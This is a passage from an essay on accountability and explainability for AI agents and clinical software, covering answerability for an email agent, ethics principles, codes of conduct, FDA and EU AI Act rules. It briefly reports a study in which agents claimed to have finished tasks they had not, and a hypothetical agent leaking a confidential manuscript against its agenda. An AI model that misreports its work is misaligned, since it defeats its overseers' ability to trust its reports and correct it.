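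Baum, Kiener and colleagues identify four ways in which the arrangement can fail. For the secretary agent, they could look like this:

| Failure | Example | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never writes down that students have priority | The head of the group |
| Translation | The system turns "students first, except near a deadline" into a rigid rule | The provider |
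| Compliance | The agent forwards a confidential manuscript although the agenda forbids it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the week's refusals with the agenda | The head of the group, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

Harm can also occur when nothing on this list has gone wrong. Suppose a confidential draft leaks through a kind of exchange nobody had reason to expect. Baum, Kiener and colleagues apply Kiener's strict answerability here, so even though the head of the group is not at fault, she owes the draft's author an account of the leak. She couldn't have stopped it as it happened, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks, and they think that is enough to make her answerable.

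This fits someone who chose the agent and wrote its agenda, but it fits less well if her university installed the agent and dictated most of the agenda. The paper acknowledges that employers and regulators may restrict what she can write, but treats this as a limit on when its account works. Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have causal power, and that requirement should apply to writing the agenda too. If she couldn't change the rule that caused the harm, the university should answer for it.

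### Luck and the appearance of control

Two equally careful heads of research groups might write identical agendas. If only one of them receives an odd message that their rules don't cover, and a manuscript leaks as a result, it seems unfair that only that person should have to answer for anything. Philosophers call this problem moral luck.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues reply that both women are answerable for what their agents do, however events turn out. Luck affects only what kind of answer each can give, and a careful person whose agenda missed something unforeseeable has an excuse. They add that accepting some luck is part of taking on any role.

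The reply keeps bad luck from automatically turning into blame. It does less about the unequal burden, because nobody will ask the second woman to explain a leak that never happened. Hindsight is another danger, because once the manuscript has leaked, the missing rule will look obvious and people may call an unlucky agenda careless. A dated copy of the agenda, with a record of the cases the first woman tested it on, could protect her as a doctor's notes do.

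The other objection is that agendas, logs and inspection reports can create an illusion of control. An organisation could fill in all the documents while the agent behaves as before. According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues, their account can't prevent this, but it makes the illusion detectable. A real agenda gives reasons, not just rules, a real inspection looks at patterns across many actions, and the person in charge remains answerable whether or not she has done the paperwork.

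This works only if someone inspects the agent's messages, and it is not in the organisation's interest to expose its own pretence. The student whose meeting the agent declined sees one polite email and can't know about the others. Baum, Kiener and colleagues acknowledge that affected people need recognised standing and resources to challenge what an agent did, and that their proposal doesn't supply these. Green's demand for evidence before adoption would also help here. An organisation could plant a few forbidden requests among the agent's messages, then check whether the agent refuses them and whether the inspection finds any it accepts.

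### Explanations for inspection

Herbert needs an explanation in time to accept or reject one piece of advice. The head of the research group needs a record that lets her work out, days later, what the agent has been doing and which part of the agenda to change. Suppose the agent declined 40 of 120 meeting requests in a week, including 12 of the 15 from students, so that it refused 80% of students' requests and about 27% of the others. Each refusal may come with a true explanation, such as "the slot was already taken", and she could read all 40 without noticing anything wrong. She would see the problem if she compared the refusal rates, and the explanations could then help her find its cause.

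Baum, Kiener and colleagues therefore require that a person can check the agent's actions against the agenda, individually and in bulk. Accurate justifications would not be enough if there were too many for anyone to read. They also require that the agenda can express reasons with exceptions, and that the person's revisions to it reach the agent reliably and quickly. They think people should wait to deploy high-risk agents that can't yet meet these requirements.

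They suspect that current agents fall short, citing a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed that they had not. An inspector who relies on an agent's own account would miss this kind of failure. She needs an independent record of which messages the agent sent and which files it opened, and can then use its stated reasons to interpret that record.

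Later inspection can correct a pattern of refusals, because the students can still have their meetings next week, but it can't undo the leak of a manuscript that is already in someone else's inbox. The agenda should therefore make the agent stop and ask before it does anything irreversible. The head of the group is then in Herbert's position again, with one decision to make, and she needs an explanation she can check, enough time to check it, and the power to refuse.

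## Whether general AI ethics principles can guide practice

Governments, companies and professional bodies have tried to put demands like these into short principles, above all that AI should be explainable or transparent. If Herbert's company adopted that principle, he still wouldn't know whether 96 seconds was long enough for an application, or whether a list of April's weak points counted as an explanation. Critics conclude that such principles guide nobody. Defenders reply that people are supposed to add the details for each use.

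### How explanation became a principle

Medical ethicists commonly work with four principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for autonomy, and justice. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls et al., 2018) compared these with 47 principles from six documents on AI, including a UK House of Lords report. The medical principles covered much of what was in the documents, but all six also included the need for people to be able to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them. The paper therefore added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

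They argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. People can't tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it is doing, and they can't sensibly choose what to delegate to it unless they know how it would act in their place. Justice requires holding people accountable for bad outcomes, which requires "some understanding of why this outcome arose".

That last step is a version of the claim that responsibility requires explanation. Using one word for both makes the claim seem more certain than it is, because a hospital can appoint someone to answer for software that nobody understands. Engineers can also fully understand a system even when no one will take responsibility for its errors.

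Explainability spread quickly as a principle in AI ethics guidelines. According to a comparison in *From What to How* (2019), the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines include explicability, while the OECD's principles list accountability separately from transparency and explainability. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of guidelines, 88% of them published after 2016. They counted explainability and explicability under transparency, which appeared in 73 of the 84 sets, more than any other theme. Responsibility appeared in 60.

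These counts exaggerate how much the guidelines agree. Some guidelines called for organisations to disclose source code, others the limits of a system, the evidence for using it, or the money invested in it. Most presented transparency as a way to reduce harm, but a few linked it to democracy. Data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main supporters of audits, whereas companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Few guidelines defined responsibility, and different guidelines assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or industry. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) add that groups may agree only because they have read one another's work.

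### Why principles work better in medicine

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that AI developers have borrowed medicine's principles without the four things that make them work in medicine.

One is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a formal duty to put the patient's interests first. Private developers' main duty is to shareholders. If an employer wants cheap screening and April wants a fair hearing, they will dispute what "explainable" means.

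Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, stressed doctors' duty to do what they judged best for patients. Abuses such as the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study later led to specific rules for research, and the profession came to give more weight to patients' own choices. AI developers, by contrast, come from many fields with different traditions, and they may never see the people their decisions harm.

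Medicine also relies on tested methods for turning principles into rules, mainly ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents, so doctors rarely reason directly from the four principles. Each step from a principle to a rule involves a further moral choice, and Mittelstadt points out that agreement on the principle does not justify the rule. For example, the organisations behind the 73 documents that mention transparency could all favour transparency without agreeing that a bank must publish its credit formula.

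Finally, software engineers usually don't need a licence, so they have none to lose if they are negligent, as a doctor would. The main professional bodies for computing can expel members, but expelled members can keep working. A company therefore risks nothing by signing a set of principles, and may improve its reputation.

Mittelstadt's comparison applies more strongly to Herbert's company than to a hospital, where a doctor who uses AI still has a licence to lose and a patient whose interests come first. The law has also changed since 2019, when Mittelstadt wrote that principles would count as a success if they produced a regulatory framework with clear duties to the people affected. The EU's AI Act, whose recitals refer to the Commission's ethics guidelines, creates some binding duties, though it doesn't require developers to put the interests of the people affected first.

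Even in medicine, principles can conflict. Whittlestone and colleagues quote the House of Lords report, which rejects any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Taken literally, this rule would forbid an unexplained diagnostic system that saves lives. Whittlestone and colleagues recommend studying such conflicts openly, partly because some are temporary, and better methods may provide both accuracy and an explanation.

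Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further, calling AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can define "fairness" to suit a product it has already designed, and isolated because the industry and its training courses largely ignore ethics. As an example of toothlessness, Munn describes an advisory council that Google announced in 2019, which would have reviewed projects against the company's AI principles but had no power to stop them. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, similarly observes that no law requires anyone to be ethical.

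Munn thinks principles also do harm by drawing money and attention away from better remedies, such as audits. But an organisation can use its principles as the standard for an audit. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that a company's internal auditors check each system against the company's declared principles before release, and treat failure to meet them as a risk. The auditors would first need a definition of failure, which a principle such as "our systems are explainable" doesn't provide.

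### Whether codes change what people do

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then chose between two actions in each of 11 situations, most adapted from real dilemmas developers had described online.

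The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. This is weaker evidence against codes than it seems, partly because the comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore tested what a detailed code adds to a general appeal. Some situations also left little room for improvement. In one, 32 of the 34 students without the code chose to stay late at work rather than copy confidential data to a personal drive. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest effect. In the situation about collecting user data, 29% of people with the code and 41% of those without it chose the first option, a gap that could be due to chance.

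A news story may have had more influence. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Of the 105 professionals, only one mentioned the scandal, and 42 had agreed to write the software. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but a remembered case shows what a rule means in practice, as precedents do in medicine.

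Research in other fields on whether ethics codes change behaviour is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of conduct at work, which found that having a code made no discernible difference unless the organisation enforced it and made it part of its culture. Similarly, Munn describes a study of five companies developing AI, in which everyone interviewed said ethics was important but nobody said that their development work took it into account.

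None of this research tested a principle of explicability, and it is mostly about people who build software, not the hospitals or employers that buy it. Still, given this research, a hospital is unlikely to choose better software just because it has put "explainable" in a policy document.

### Specifying a principle

Defenders of principles can accept most of this criticism. *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* concedes that principles are open to the critics' complaints as a starting point for rules, but argues that they also have a role in shaping a profession's culture, so that people are readier to adopt and follow detailed rules when they come. That fits the finding that codes work when they are part of an organisation's culture, though it doesn't show that publishing principles creates such a culture.

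Beauchamp and Childress, the philosophers best known for the four principles of medical ethics, have always held that people must specify principles for particular situations and balance them when they conflict. In Henry Richardson's account, specifying a general norm means narrowing it by adding who must do what, for whom, when and how. For example, "respect patients' autonomy" might become "a surgeon must tell a patient about the serious risks of an operation before the patient consents". The surgeon can act on the narrower rule and use the principle to understand why the rule exists and how to extend it to unforeseen cases.

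Floridi and colleagues wanted something similar for AI. They expected explicability to need separate frameworks for different industries and recommended audits, compensation for victims and a European agency to supervise AI products. So it is unfair to treat their principle as a complete set of instructions. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) has since proposed a method for applying AI principles in defence.

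But someone has to choose the details, and people can defend different choices as following from the same principle. Mittelstadt is still right that each step needs its own justification. Trying to apply the principle is the easiest way to see how much it leaves undecided.

### A hospital chooses a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital wants software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts a nurse when a patient seems to be in danger. Its policy says that AI must be explainable. The policy does rule out some products, such as one whose maker forbids the hospital to tell nurses how often the alarm is wrong. But it leaves the buyers with at least six questions:

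- **To whom?** The nurse who hears the alarm, the doctor who prescribes antibiotics, the hospital's managers and the patient's family need different explanations.
- **About what?** The explanation could cover one alarm or the system's performance across all patients.
- **When?** Staff could receive it before the purchase, as the alarm sounds, or after a death.
- **How accurately?** A short list of symptoms is quick to read but may leave out what set off the alarm.
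- **At what cost in performance?** A system that people can read may miss more cases.
- **Who then answers for errors?** It could be the nurse, the doctor, the hospital or the maker.

If Robbins is right that decisions rather than systems need explaining, the buyers must also say which decision they mean. Calling a doctor to the bedside needs less justification than starting or withholding a drug.

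The question about performance is the hardest. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis. A simple points score, which nurses can read, detects 35 of them, and a neural network detects 40 with the same number of false alarms. Beneficence seems to favour the network, while explicability seems to favour the points score, and the list of principles doesn't rank one principle above the other.

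Canca (2020) separates values that matter for their own sake, such as autonomy, from principles that protect them, such as transparency. On this view, the hospital should ask what the explanation would do for patients. Nurses who can see that a patient's blood pressure is falling may act sooner than nurses who see only a number. If staff respond in time to 80% of the points score's correct alarms but only 60% of the network's, they will treat 28 patients in time with the score and 24 with the network. If they respond equally well to both, the network is better. The hospital can run a trial to measure how staff respond to each.

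This turns much, but not all, of the conflict between principles into a question of fact. Coeckelbergh would say that patients are owed reasons out of respect, whether or not the reasons improve their treatment. For sepsis, his argument seems a weak justification for accepting more deaths, since staff can talk to the family afterwards. It would be stronger if the software were choosing which patients receive a scarce treatment.

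### The American test

A 2016 US law sets a much more specific requirement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software, but the law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To be exempt, the software must meet several criteria, the fourth of which is that it enables a professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that software that fails any criterion is a device, which the FDA can regulate.

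The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, last revised on 29 January 2026, recommends telling the reviewing professional what the software is for, which patient information it uses, how it reaches recommendations, and how its developers tested it. The professional should also see relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data. All of this should be in plain language, with the most important information first. The guidance isn't binding, so a developer can meet the criterion in another way.

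In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker identifies the users and patients and reports that it trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The program still fails the test because the doctor can't tell which details of the patient's record it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. A buyer who knew only that AI should be "explainable" might have accepted the program.

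The sepsis alert fails too, however well its maker explains it. The FDA holds that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and it lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, though Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists gives this claim only mixed support. Even if the claim is wrong, an explanation that nobody has time to read can't support an independent judgement.

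For urgent decisions, the American rule puts reliability before explanation, as London would. The manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator that the device is reliable, rather than leaving the nurse to check each alarm. The hospital should still test the alert on its own patients.

The rule is harder to apply between the clear cases. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce its device requirements against software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days of a lung transplant. It does intend to regulate software that uses daily readings to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital treatment, partly because it considers that decision time-critical. It is unclear how the FDA would treat a program that lists patients whom a doctor should check for infection on the next day's ward round. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support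 (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

Unlike most principles, the exemption gives developers a commercial reason to explain their software. But it rests on the assumption that a professional who can review the basis of a recommendation will catch its errors. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians often missed a model's errors, even when images showed that it was relying on irrelevant features. The exemption wouldn't cover that model, because it analysed X-rays, but clinicians could make the same mistake with exempt software that uses only written records. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information, but it would be safer to test whether users reject bad recommendations.

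### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight arrangements under Article 14, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must describe features that help explain individual outputs only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly require an explanation of every output.

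A sepsis alert would normally be high-risk in the EU because it is part of a regulated medical device, so Article 13 will not apply to it until August 2028. For the same reason, Article 86 would not give patients a right to an explanation.

The two rules answer the hospital's six questions differently:

| Question | FDA's fourth criterion | Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| To whom? | The professional using the software | The organisation using the system |
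| About what? | The software, its testing and the recommendation for this patient | Mainly the system's purpose, performance, risks and oversight |
| When? | In time for her to review it before deciding | In instructions supplied with the system |
| How accurately? | Enough to understand the basis, with no set test of faithfulness | Instructions must be correct, with no set test of faithfulness for explanations of outputs |
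| At what cost in performance? | An opaque system can still qualify as a regulated device | No fixed trade-off |
| Who answers for errors? | Not settled | Not settled |

In the United States, a good enough explanation can help software avoid regulation as a device. In the EU, transparency is only one of a provider's duties, which also include accuracy and risk management. The European approach depends less on a nurse's ability to spot mistakes, but the American one is more detailed about what she should be able to see when software advises her about a particular patient and she has time to think.

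Both rules leave the faithfulness of explanations largely to judgement. If the alert's display lists "fever" and "low blood pressure" when the network mainly responded to a doctor's earlier order for a blood test, the nurse will think the software has detected something new. Before buying the software, the hospital could check for this by removing the blood test from some old records and seeing which alerts disappear.

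The hospital also has to decide what a nurse should do when the alarm sounds at night for a patient who looks well. It could require her to call a doctor within ten minutes, or let her wait and repeat the measurements. If she waits and the patient dies, whether she deserves blame depends partly on which instruction she had, how many of that night's alarms were false and how many other patients she was looking after. The managers who wrote the instruction and set the staffing should answer for those choices.
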